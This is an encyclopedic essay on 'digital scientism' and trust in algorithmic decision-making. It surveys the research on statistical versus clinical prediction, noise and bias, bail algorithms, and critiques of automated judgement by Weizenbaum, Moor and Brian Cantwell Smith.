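# Digital scientism and trust in self-sufficient AI decision-making

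## What "digital scientism" means

Digital scientism is a critical term for the belief that data and algorithms are the best or only sound basis for a decision, including one about values. A case from criminal justice illustrates the critics' concern. Some authorities have digital tools for identifying detainees who will need extra support after release. *Distrust of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, mentions the use of such tools to determine whether detainees are released at all, and calls this mission creep.

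A high score for need is a reason to find somebody housing or a place on a drug programme, but it does not settle whether the person should stay in custody. That depends on what the law allows and on how much risk the public should bear for the sake of one person's liberty. Once the score is used to decide release, it can count against the people it was designed to help, without anyone having to argue that it should.

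The phrase "digital scientism" has no settled definition, and it is unclear who coined it. Here it refers to a belief, and the corresponding practice is self-sufficient AI decision-making, which means treating an AI output as a finished decision that needs no further human reasons. Both leave out deliberation, which means weighing reasons, including reasons about which ends to pursue, in a way that people can explain and challenge. The belief and the practice don't always occur together. For example, a short-staffed agency has the practice without the belief if it decides its cases by score because nobody has time to read the files, while everyone there knows that the score is crude.

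### Scientism, strong and weak

Scientism is the view that science is the best or only source of knowledge. The English word became common only in the mid-20th century, according to Eric Martin's entry *Scientism* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One likely influence was the economist Friedrich Hayek, who complained in 1942 about people imitating the techniques and vocabulary of the natural sciences in fields where these may not fit.

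Strong scientism is the view that scientific knowledge is the only knowledge there is. Ordinary knowledge makes this view hard to defend. A father does not need a study to know that his toddler likes to be tickled. A defender must either deny that the father knows this or define "science" so broadly that it covers any sensible way of finding things out, which leaves the view with little content.

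Critics also argue that strong scientism, the view that only science gives knowledge, refutes itself. No experiment or survey has established this view, because it is a philosophical thesis about science. So if it is true, nobody can know that it is, and by their own standard, its defenders should not assert it. This objection does not prove the view false.

The philosopher Moti Mizrahi, in *For and Against Scientism*, defends the weaker thesis that scientific knowledge is the best knowledge we have. On this view, historians and legal scholars produce real knowledge, but it ranks below scientific knowledge. Weak scientism avoids the charge of self-refutation because a philosophical argument for it could still yield knowledge. Mizrahi also argues that the evidence for it can itself be scientific, since samples of research show that scientific fields publish more than non-scientific ones and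 that other researchers cite their work more. He combines this evidence with the sciences' record of explaining and predicting things, and of making things that work, in an inductive argument, which makes its conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Mizrahi answers the objection that this uses science to justify science by arguing that the same standard would rule out proofs of the rules of inference in logic.

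The main evidence here is the record of successful prediction. Counts of papers and citations are a proxy for the worth of a field's findings, but they also reflect the field's size and funding. A critic can accept that the counts are accurate and still deny that they measure that worth.

Even if weak scientism is right, it is a thesis about knowledge, and a decision also needs an aim. Martin's entry distinguishes another sense of scientism that moves towards digital scientism, in which science provides conclusive guidance to action and rational policymakers simply "follow the science". Using evidence in policy is scientistic in this sense only when it treats scientific authority as the guide and gives little weight to other political concerns.

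The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a Cold War example of scientism that looks very much like a precursor of the digital version. A group of scientists came to think that being rational meant applying algorithmic rules automatically. They hoped that game theory, linear programming and formal models of conflict would replace the tacit judgement that Aristotle called practical wisdom, and some of their work became US policy on nuclear deterrence.

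### Four claims that can come apart

Digital scientism combines four claims:

1. The measurement claim: what matters to a decision can be measured.
2. The objectivity claim: a computed answer is more objective than a human one.
3. The sufficiency claim: the computed answer needs no further reasons.
4. The values claim: all of this holds for questions of value as well as questions of fact.

In a February 2013 column that the Las Vegas Sun also ran, New York Times columnist David Brooks described something close to the measurement and objectivity claims. He listed the cultural assumptions that seemed to him to accompany large amounts of data, including that "everything that can be measured should be measured". This is milder than the measurement claim that everything important can be measured, because a person can want to measure everything measurable and still think that some important things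 can't be measured. For the detainees, the measurement claim means that the database fields cover everything relevant to whether someone should be released.

Another assumption on Brooks's list was that data is a clear lens that filters out emotion and ideology, which is the objectivity claim almost word for word. *Presentación de la sección sobre Inteligencia artificial, datos y objetividad*, a Spanish introduction to a set of papers on AI and objectivity, questions a bolder claim about research, that learning algorithms with enough data could make useful predictions in every field without hypotheses or theories, and that the resulting knowledge would be free of values. The ideal behind this claim is much older than computers, and Social Research's *Persons Without Qualities* (2019) calls algorithms and AI its purest form yet.

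A decision takes more than an objective measurement. A thermometer is more objective than a hand on a child's forehead, but the parent who reads it still has to decide whether to send the child to school. Yet people easily move from believing that a tool is objective to believing that it is sufficient. *(Non)-neutrality of science and algorithms* (2020) describes how this happens in politics. People assume that data, models and algorithms carry an impartial truth, then present political decisions as if they followed logically from it, so that there seems to be nothing left to discuss.

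The values claim, the most ambitious of the four, is that data could settle value judgments too. Suppose a tool correctly estimates that 30 of every 100 people with a certain score will be arrested again within two years. Whether that is too many to allow release depends on how much weight liberty should have against safety. An official can program a cut-off into the tool so that it returns "release" or "hold" for each person, but choosing the cut-off is still the official's value judgment. Scientific American's *Ethics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* takes the opposite view to the values claim. It accuses an algorithm for predicting reoffending of flouting the presumption of innocence, and it argues that decisions have to meet a higher standard than statistical accuracy.

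Many people hold something like the measurement and objectivity claims without holding the sufficiency claim. *A data science axiology* (2023), for example, is very enthusiastic about data science. It recalls the caricature of grey-beards deciding important matters on hunches, and it credits data science with exploring alternatives at a scale and speed beyond every other method of discovery, free of the limits of human concepts. It also treats a decision as something that can be expressed as a data problem. But in its account, data science produces evidence for or against a decision that humans are making, which doesn't require the sufficiency claim.

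In *What You'll Do Next*, Brooks (2013) wrote that most advocates of big data understand it as "a tool, not a worldview". He compared big data to the coach who sits high in the booth at a football game and sees patterns that others miss, while the head coach and the players still have to be on the field.

People can also accept the sufficiency claim for some narrow factual questions without committing themselves to any view about values. Almost everyone does this when a program adds up a column of figures, since they accept the total without asking for further reasons.

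### Dataism, the Digital Enchantment and techno-religion

Dataism is the best known of several related labels. Brooks introduced it, spelled "data-ism", as a name for what he called the rising philosophy of the day. He said he approached it sceptically, but he credited data with correcting intuition. For example, political scientists found that running 1,000 more commercials than an opponent in a county brought an advantage of only 0.19 percent in the 2004 US election, although candidates believe that advertising wins votes.

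The historian Yuval Noah Harari greatly broadened the term "dataism" in *The Rise of Data Religion*. Dataists, as he describes them, believe that the universe is a flow of data and that organisms are algorithms. They expect that with enough biometric data and computing power, an external algorithm will understand people better than people understand themselves. Authority will then pass to the algorithm, they think, and democratic elections will become "as obsolete as rain dances". Digital scientism doesn't require this theory of what the world is made of, since a judge may defer to a score without having any opinion on whether organisms are algorithms.

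Harari (2016), in *Big data, Google and the end of free will*, argues that calculation increasingly guides the most important medical decisions, and cites the genetic test that the actress Angelina Jolie took in 2013. The test could detect a risk that feelings of health or illness could not reveal. But it was not sufficient to make the decision, because a patient still has to decide how much surgery or worry it is worth to reduce that risk.

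Harari describes this creed but does not seem to profess it. Luc Barter Moulaison's student essay *Dialektik des Dataismus* quotes him calling the critical examination of dataist dogma the most urgent political and economic project of the century. Briggs's blog post *The New Religion Of Dataism (Another Version Of Man-As-God)* calls dataism an optimistic, practical implementation of scientism, though it wrongly credits Harari with coining the word "dataism".

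In *Dispelling the Digital Enchantment* (2023), the legal scholar Karen Yeung applies the term "Digital Enchantment" to policymakers. She means a kind of fairy tale in which digital technology reliably solves social problems, does no significant harm, and needs freedom from regulation to do its work. Yeung traces the tale mainly to the technology industry, so the term also implies a motive. She also distinguishes between software that performs its function and software that solves the problem it was bought to solve. For example, ten London police trials of live facial recognition processed more than half a million faces and led to nine arrests.

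Michael Latzer's 2025 article *Digitalization, AI and the rise of techno-religion* shifts the focus from policymakers to society at large, including ordinary users and their habits. He describes techno-religion as a belief system with myths and rituals but no church, in which people consult algorithms much as they once consulted oracles and blind faith partly replaces informed trust. He accepts that many uses of AI are entirely secular.

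None of these writers is describing their own view, and neither are those who use the pejorative label "digital scientism". Scientism in general has few declared defenders, and critics have often built their criticism into the definition. The philosopher Susan Haack, for example, called it an "exaggerated kind of deference towards science". Mizrahi objects that such definitions beg the question, and agrees with other philosophers that no one could recognise their own view in them, since no one thinks their own deference exaggerated.

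The risk of attacking a straw man is therefore considerable. Yeung admits that the Digital Enchantment rarely appears as one coherent story and that her version of it is partial and subjective. A critic who accuses a particular person of digital scientism has to show that this person holds the sufficiency claim or the values claim. Praise for a model's accuracy shows neither, and there would be fair grounds to object if someone applied the label to *A data science axiology*.

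The concept can still apply even though few people say they hold the view. Martin points out that an idea can become so common that people no longer see it as open to dispute. A release procedure can also follow the sufficiency claim exactly even if no official has ever stated it.

### Reliance and trust

"Trusting" AI can refer to two attitudes. Reliance means acting on an output because one expects it to be accurate. Trust is reliance that also credits the other party with goodwill or responsibility. Survey answers about trust in AI may reflect either attitude.

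*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. The paper criticizes the European Commission's expert group on AI, which had called for trustworthy AI and counted the technology itself among the things that should earn trust.

The argument starts from trust between people. Someone who trusts another person to do something is confident that the other will do it, believes the other is competent, and is vulnerable if it goes wrong. AI can meet all three conditions. A passenger in a self-driving car may be confident in the software and think it competent, and would suffer from its mistakes. But in Ryan's account, trust between people also involves the possibility of betrayal and an expectation about motives.

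People are disappointed when a lift is out of order, but they feel betrayed when a friend gives away a secret. Ryan borrows an example to show that this difference does not depend on how well someone behaves. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff decently only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him and would be disappointed if he stopped, but he could not betray them because they never trusted him.

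Philosophers disagree about which motive, if any, trust requires. On the affective account, the trusted person acts from goodwill and is moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. Ryan argues that AI has no feelings, so nothing it does matters to it and nobody's dependence can move it. On the normative account, the trusted person has a commitment and can be blamed for failing to meet it. AI cannot bear responsibility in this way. On the rational account, trust is a prediction about behaviour, and motives are irrelevant. AI easily meets this standard, but Ryan argues that the account describes reliance rather than trust.

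Other philosophers have argued that some form of trust in machines is possible. Mark Coeckelbergh suggests that an artefact can appear to people as a sort of social other and so attract a "quasi trust". Ryan considers this misplaced trust. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani argue that people trust whole networks of humans and artificial agents, such as the auction site eBay. Ryan replies that eBay users trust the company and the people who run it, but only rely on its algorithms.

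Much of this depends on how trust is defined, and someone who prefers the rational account can still say that people trust AI. But Ryan has a practical reason to resist saying so. Whichever definition is used, calling a machine trustworthy makes it easier for the firms that build and use it to deny responsibility for the harm it does.

The argument's scope is a more serious limit. Ryan deals only with narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative. Today's general-purpose models do not fit the definition of narrow AI well, so the claim that nothing matters to an AI system would need a new argument for them. The point about responsibility applies to them more easily, at least as long as the law requires a person or company to answer for what a system does.

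The distinction also makes the sufficiency claim easier to judge. Ryan cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who observes that competent people with the same evidence should come to agree about how reliable something is, but no one expects them to agree about whom to trust. Testing can therefore help show whether a program should be relied on for a given prediction, by comparing its record with that of the people who would otherwise make the prediction.

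## The case for trusting calculation over human judgement

Researchers began to compare rules with people in this way in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess used the records of men paroled from three Illinois prisons to note 21 facts about each man, such as his age, type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. He then simply counted the favourable facts. Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, while 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five did.

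Burgess's count was correct for 86% of the men it classified as safe, and two prison psychiatrists were correct for 85% and 80% of the men they classified as safe. Among the men classified as likely to violate parole, the count was correct for 51%, and the psychiatrists for 30% and 51%. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes three psychiatrists rather than two, and reports that they were slightly more accurate than the count in predicting successes but much less accurate in predicting failures. The count also classified every man, while the psychiatrists left many cases undecided, probably including some of the hardest.

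### Meehl's question

The psychologist Paul Meehl made this kind of contest famous with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He distinguished two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, someone considers the evidence, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In mechanical prediction, a fixed procedure produces the conclusion, so anyone who follows it correctly gets the same result. Statistical prediction is mechanical prediction based on how often things happened in past cases.

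A formula can predict better than experts even when the evidence it uses is impressionistic. In 1941 a researcher named Wittman built a 30-item scale to forecast how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were interpretations of the sort psychiatrists made every day, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and Wittman chose the weights by judgement. The scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff. Among those who didn't improve, the figures were 85% and 49%.

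Meehl asked only whether clinicians or statistical methods predict better when there are few possible outcomes and both have the same information. He had about 20 studies, and Grove and Meehl later concluded that the statistical method did at least as well in all of them. In several, the clinicians had extra information. In a 1943 study by Theodore Sarbin, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades using test scores, school records, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page form and an interview. An equation with two of those items, an aptitude score and high school grades, matched the counsellors for women and beat them for men.

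Meehl still thought clinics needed clinicians. As Recht points out, he considered their expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, and someone had to observe the patient and write down what mattered.

### How crude a rule can be

An ordinary statistical formula multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results, with weights chosen to fit past outcomes as closely as possible. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, examined formulas whose weights fit much less well. The weights can all be equal, once the variables are on a common scale, or even random, provided that each variable counts in the right direction, so that a higher test score never counts against an applicant.

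The table gives four of the comparisons Dawes summarised. The figures are correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Prediction task | Human judges | Equation imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, 29 clinical psychologists | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
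| Illinois students' grades, 80 judges from Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, 41 judges from Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon, admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

Random weights did better on average than the judges in all four. Equal weights beat the fitted ones in three, because a formula fitted to a small sample also fits chance patterns in that sample. Dawes advised having 15 or 20 cases for every variable before trusting fitted weights over equal ones. The figure for the admissions committee is uncertain because only 23 of the 111 students had comparable committee ratings.

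None of these correlations is very high. One dean, comparing a correlation of .4 for the formula with .2 for the committee, told Dawes that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in the students' later ratings, and the committee for 4%. He saw no reason to assume that anybody could predict the rest, which depended on things like luck, love affairs and whether a research group fell apart.

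His most memorable rule predicts a couple's happiness by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, only two argued more often than they had sex, and all 12 unhappy couples did. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells the finding but cautions that researchers should ask about happiness before the couple starts counting, since one woman who did the count decided to get a divorce.

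Dawes thought that people were good at choosing what information to look at and bad at combining it. He said more than once that the trick was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In a 1972 study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall ratings were practically unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a statistical formula could predict survival from the features that the same doctors had recorded.

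### The 136 studies

William Grove and colleagues published the best-known summary of this research in 2000. It covered 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, from diagnoses and parole violations to business failures. By Recht's account, the mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 46% of the studies, the two methods were close in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in under 6%. In an early count in 1996, Grove and Meehl had found the mechanical method clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two methods close in 64, and the clinicians clearly more accurate in 8. They treated a difference as clear if it was about as large as the gap between being right 50% and 60% of the time.

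The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never less. Their training and experience made little difference to the result. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find a field in which clinicians did better, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a second meta-analysis, covering 48 predictions, with similar results. Statistics did better in 52% of them, the two methods were comparable in 38%, and the clinicians did better in 10%.

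Writers sympathetic to formulas often summarise these results by saying that formulas are almost always equal or superior to human judgement. That is accurate, but it combines wins with ties, and the formula clearly won slightly less than half the time. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are usually cheaper. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. They also give a counterexample in which a commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, while a psychologist paid $30 an hour could interpret the test in 10 to 40 minutes. A tie therefore favours the formula only if the formula is cheaper.

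The meta-analysis also qualifies Dawes's result. Unweighted sums may beat experts, but in the meta-analysis they did less well than formulas with fitted weights.

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout summarised the research in a "Golden Rule" that, given the same evidence, statistical rules predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts, and usually more so. This is a strong claim about prediction, but one can accept it without believing that data can settle questions of value.

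### Bias and noise

An equation that imitates a judge can predict better than the judge without using any information the judge lacks, because it applies the judge's policy the same way every time and so removes the judge's inconsistency.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this inconsistency noise in their book *Noise*. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements that ought to agree, whereas bias is the average error. In an example from the book, cited in Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, insurance executives expected their underwriters to differ by around 10% when judging the same case, but they actually differed by about 55%.

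The two kinds of error combine in a simple formula:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

This is because each error is the sum of the average error, or bias, and a deviation from that average. When the errors are squared and averaged, the term containing the product of these two parts disappears because the deviations average to zero. That leaves the square of the bias plus the average squared deviation, which is the square of the noise.

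Suppose a judge's estimates are unbiased, but their errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The mean squared error is 0² + 10² = 100. A rule that is always 5 points too high has a mean squared error of 5² + 0² = 25. On this measure the rule is far better, even though the judge is right on average.

The average error doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If the score measures risk and a court detains everyone who scores 60 or more, the rule wrongly detains every person whose true score is between 55 and 60, and running it again gives the same result. The judge's mistakes go in both directions, and if they follow a bell curve, the judge is closer to the truth than the rule in about 38% of cases. Over 1,000 cases, the rule's 5-point errors add up to 5,000 points, while the judge's errors largely cancel and typically leave a total error of around 316 points. An insurer concerned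 with its total exposure might reasonably prefer the judge.

A constant error is easy to correct by subtracting it, but people can only discover it if they know the right answers. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend a "noise audit", in which an organisation gives the same cases to several employees and measures how much they disagree. This works without anyone knowing the right answers, but for the same reason it can't detect a bias that everyone shares. A bias may also differ between groups of people, which raises questions of fairness.

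Kahneman wanted fixed rules, such as the Apgar score that doctors use to assess newborn babies, only for fairly simple judgements. He thought a simple rule would not do for underwriting and criminal sentencing, and recommended a more disciplined process in which people assess each aspect of a case separately and delay their overall intuition until the end. He also wanted to keep variety where it is valuable, as among film reviewers.

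Recht offers a more sceptical explanation, that rules win because researchers score both sides on their average performance. Suppose 100 parolees look identical in the data and 30 of them will reoffend. A forecaster gives each man a probability of reoffending, and the penalty is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if he reoffends and 0 if he doesn't. Giving everyone 30% produces an average penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible for any single number. If a forecaster instead gives half the men 10% and the other half 50%, with no ability to tell who will reoffend, the average penalty is 0.25. The penalty rises by 0.04 because this noise moves each forecast 0.2 away from 30%, and 0.2 squared is 0.04.

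Once researchers agree to score forecasts by their average performance, the best forecast for people who look the same in the data is the rate for their group. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best method. He thinks this makes statistical rules superior to human judgement almost by definition.

This seems right when both sides have the same information and the future resembles the past. But it doesn't explain why people rarely beat the calculation even when they have extra information. A counsellor who has interviewed a student has such information, and a clinician who could tell which 30 of the 100 men would reoffend would easily beat the group rate. The mathematics allows this, so its rarity is an empirical finding about people.

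### Bail decisions in New York

Bail is a promising use for algorithmic prediction because American law bases the decision to jail a defendant before trial on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a machine-learning algorithm on New York City cases to predict that behaviour, then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. They estimated that crime could fall by up to 24.8% with the same number of people in jail, or that courts could jail up to 42.0% fewer people with no increase in crime. They found similar results in a national dataset.

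The hard part was that nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. This matters because judges see things missing from the data. Suppose two defendants look the same on paper, but one threatens a witness in the courtroom and the judge jails only that one. An algorithm that learns from the released defendant will underestimate the danger of releasing both.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Strict and lenient judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' records show what happens when courts release the kind of person a strict judge would jail. The records can't show what would happen if courts released defendants whom even lenient judges detain. The estimates are therefore well-supported simulations, but they are weaker evidence than an experiment in which courts followed the algorithm.

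Judges may also have concerns beyond total crime, such as violence or racial inequity. The simulated gains covered violent crime too, and the team found that courts could achieve these gains while jailing fewer Black and Hispanic defendants.

In *The use of algorithms in society* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, Sunstein notes that the strictest judges were not strict only with the riskiest defendants. If they had been, they could have prevented as much crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people. He blames "Current Offense Bias", a tendency to give too much weight to the present charge. Ludwig and Mullainathan, two of the economists behind the bail study, also describe noise in the courts, where the same judge treats cases differently from one day to the next.

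Some evidence about crime prediction is less favourable to algorithms. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that ordinary people predicted reoffending as accurately as a statistical tool did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions. But the algorithms were more accurate than people on three other datasets, especially when people were not told after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get such immediate feedback, so the conditions without it are closer to a courtroom. However, the participants were laypeople, and the experiment did not test what a judge's experience adds.

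### From formulas to current AI

In an interview with Berbon (2026) in *Décider à l'ère de l'IA*, Sibony said that some AI models already make better decisions than humans and that this will become more common. He added that people will need to know when to delegate and when to stay in charge.

The older research supports this only in part. Its formulas did well on questions with a few possible outcomes, and researchers could check each forecast against what happened. Grove and Meehl noted that an interpretation does not become a statistical prediction merely because a computer prints it. The same applies to a language model that reads a parole file and recommends release. The model may well be more accurate than the parole board, but the success of Burgess's count is no evidence that it is. Its consistency also needs testing because, unlike a formula, a language model can give different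 answers to the same question.

Fair tests on real decisions are difficult because, as in the bail study, the data for judging a new system come from the decisions of the old one. A bank, for example, knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the selective labels problem. D'Amour, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was commenting on new statistical methods by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, who demonstrated them on a criminal justice case. Better methods of this kind would make Sibony's claim easier to check for one type of decision at a time.

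### Broken legs

Meehl supplied the most famous exception to his view. If a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but somebody then learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast, they should ignore the formula. It doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare, but there are many kinds of rare events, and together they affect a good number of people.

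Clinicians often defend departing from a formula by saying that their patient is a case like this. Grove and Meehl reply that clinicians and the formula are equally accurate when they agree, so if clinicians were usually right when they disagreed with it, they would be more accurate than it overall. The studies show that they are not, so their overrides are wrong at least as often as they are right. Unlike a hip cast, a parole board's feeling that a prisoner has changed is not a plain fact with a certain effect.

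But Grove and Meehl also saw a gap in this argument. If a clinician and a formula disagree on 20 yes-or-no cases, exactly one of them is right each time. Suppose four of the cases are true "broken legs", where the clinician knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out, and the clinician gets all four right. In the other 16, the clinician has weighed the usual facts differently and is right in only four. The formula is then right in 12 cases and the clinician in eight, but someone who followed the formula except in the broken-leg cases would be right in 16. Grove and Meehl therefore suggested that clinicians might override a formula occasionally, with a high threshold for doing so. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this.

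Defenders accept other limits too. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, grants that algorithms can perpetuate discrimination through their inputs or what they predict. Grove and Meehl agree that formulas go out of date and recommend checking them periodically, but they point out that clinicians' habits do too. Recht takes this problem more seriously, warning that predictive rules can lose accuracy quickly and that medical risk scores sometimes stay the same for decades.

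### The harm of refusing a better method

The moral argument for calculation is that wrong predictions hurt people, as when a patient gets the wrong treatment or a harmless defendant spends months in jail. If one method makes fewer of these mistakes, choosing the other causes avoidable harm. Grove and Meehl conclude that using the less accurate method for such decisions is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical".

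Dawes applied this to a complaint he overheard at a fair. A young woman thought it horribly unfair that a psychology department had rejected her on the basis of numbers, without an interview, and wondered how it could tell what she was like. Dawes answered that it couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have helped. Her grades recorded years of work, and he thought it conceited to believe that half an hour's conversation would be more informative. A committee that makes an exception for someone with a low score because of a special talent also turns away someone with a higher score, whose own talents it may never have looked for.

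Grove and Meehl respond to the common objection that a formula treats a person as an object. They argue that a practitioner who chooses a less accurate method because it feels warmer is using the patient to serve the practitioner's own feelings. A doctor can follow the statistics in choosing a drug and still explain the choice kindly.

The argument is most persuasive for someone who doesn't know which person would make the decision. In Conversable Economist's *The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (2025), the blogger would want an algorithm to decide bail for a loved one if they didn't know who the judge would be. Sunstein, quoted in Thought Economics' *We have a lot of phobias around algorithms*, says that when lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces both noise and bias, the moral case for using it "starts to look really strong".

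Both statements hold only if the algorithm makes fewer of the errors that matter, and people have to decide which errors those are. Dawes's favourite example of a public decision shows how this can work. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to change to a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Each side brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, split the dispute into two questions. They asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the answers were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and not endangering bystanders. Then they asked the experts to rate each bullet on those points.

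The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. This led to a bullet with more stopping power than the one then in use and less risk of injury, and the city council accepted it. Dawes mentions in a footnote that only eight bullets were worth considering, because each of the others was worse than some alternative on one count and no better on the rest. Calculation could therefore rule out the others whatever the weights, but the choice among the eight still depended on how much a police officer's safety should count against a suspect's.

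## The argument that automated judgement displaces deliberation

Critics of automated judgement argue that a computed answer tends to end discussion of what a decision is for, even when the answer is accurate. Calculation helped to settle the Denver dispute over police bullets because the researchers first asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and the critics worry about cases where nobody asks that question.

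The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Deciding well includes choosing ends and revising them, as well as finding the means to them.
2. Calculation takes its ends as given.
3. Once a computed answer is available, people and institutions stop asking about ends.
4. So relying on computed answers removes part of the decision.

The first premise is a conceptual claim about what good decision-making is, so no experiment could settle it. The second is also mainly conceptual, although whether a particular AI system only calculates is partly a question of fact. The third is empirical, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. A company could accept the first two premises, hold a meeting every year to discuss its aims, and leave everything else to software. The word "stop" also presupposes that people were asking about ends before the software arrived.

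### Weizenbaum on judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by rephrasing what people typed as questions, and he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. He thought the program solved a limited problem, but Angus (1979) points out in *Wisdom and Machines* that many people took it for a general solution to getting computers to understand language.

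Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, complained that people had handed over to technology "the very duty to formulate questions". A simple person who heard of plans for enormous data banks might ask whether anyone needs them, whereas people with a technological outlook ask how to make them safe, which assumes that they will be built.

In the same article he compared two sorts of program. Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, rested on explicit theories. Programming errors aside, a user who disputed a result had to dispute a particular mathematical theory, and could say why. But governments and armies also relied on huge programs that teams had patched together until they worked, such as those that selected targets in Vietnam. These rested on no theory that anyone could explain. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes Weizenbaum's conclusion that there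 is then "no basis on which one can challenge 'what the machine says'".

Weizenbaum developed the argument in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. He took from the philosopher Hannah Arendt a description of policymakers who prided themselves on being rational and "did not judge; they calculated". The Social Science Research Council's summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes his distinction between deciding, which people can program, and choosing, which takes judgement. In the book's best-known passage, he granted that computers can make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and may even get some of them right, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that since nobody knows how to make computers wise, nobody should now give them tasks that demand wisdom. Berry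 (2024) also quotes this conclusion in *Judging Computation*.

In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he saw no way to set a limit on the intelligence a computer could reach. He was correcting a hostile review by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who had read his argument as a prediction that computers would never be clever enough. Weizenbaum did think a computer's intelligence would be alien to some human concerns, because a computer learns about the world differently from a person. McCarthy also saw no objection to machine psychotherapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy "cures" certain disorders too, and that patients who confided in a machine might come to see themselves as mere objects. The two men disagreed about the purpose of psychotherapy, so data on cure rates could not have settled their dispute.

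James Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979) gave a careful early reply to Weizenbaum. Moor thought Weizenbaum had confused being an outsider with being incompetent. A doctor from abroad may treat the members of a community better than any of its own members could. Moor also asked what Weizenbaum meant by "bases". If he meant the reasons a computer could give, MYCIN, a program with more than 200 rules for choosing antibiotics, was already a counterexample. It could explain why it requested a piece of information and how it had reached its advice, and in an early evaluation experts found that advice acceptable in 75% of cases.

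Moor's reply shows that the words "always and necessarily" are too strong. It is much weaker against the second premise, because MYCIN's goal was fixed. The program looked for a drug to treat the infection and did not assess whether treatment was worthwhile, as a doctor might with a dying patient. Moor held that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values, or the priorities among them. He expected people to lose little from this ban, because they rarely change their basic goals. People may rarely change goals like reducing suffering, but they often have to set priorities, as when a court sets a cut-off for releasing detainees. Moor's ban therefore covers far more decisions than he suggested.

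### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a similar distinction, between reckoning and judgement, in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Reckoning is his term for the calculative rationality that computers excel at. Philosophy Now's review of the book gives the example of chess programs that can beat any human. Smith defined judgement in an abstract for the Santa Fe Institute as "a form of dispassionate, deliberative thought". It rests on ethical commitment and responsible action, and it must suit the situation and be accountable to it.

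*On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* quotes Smith's view that the rise of AI would probably matter as much as the Scientific Revolution. But he thought nothing in AI as people then conceived it came close to judgement.

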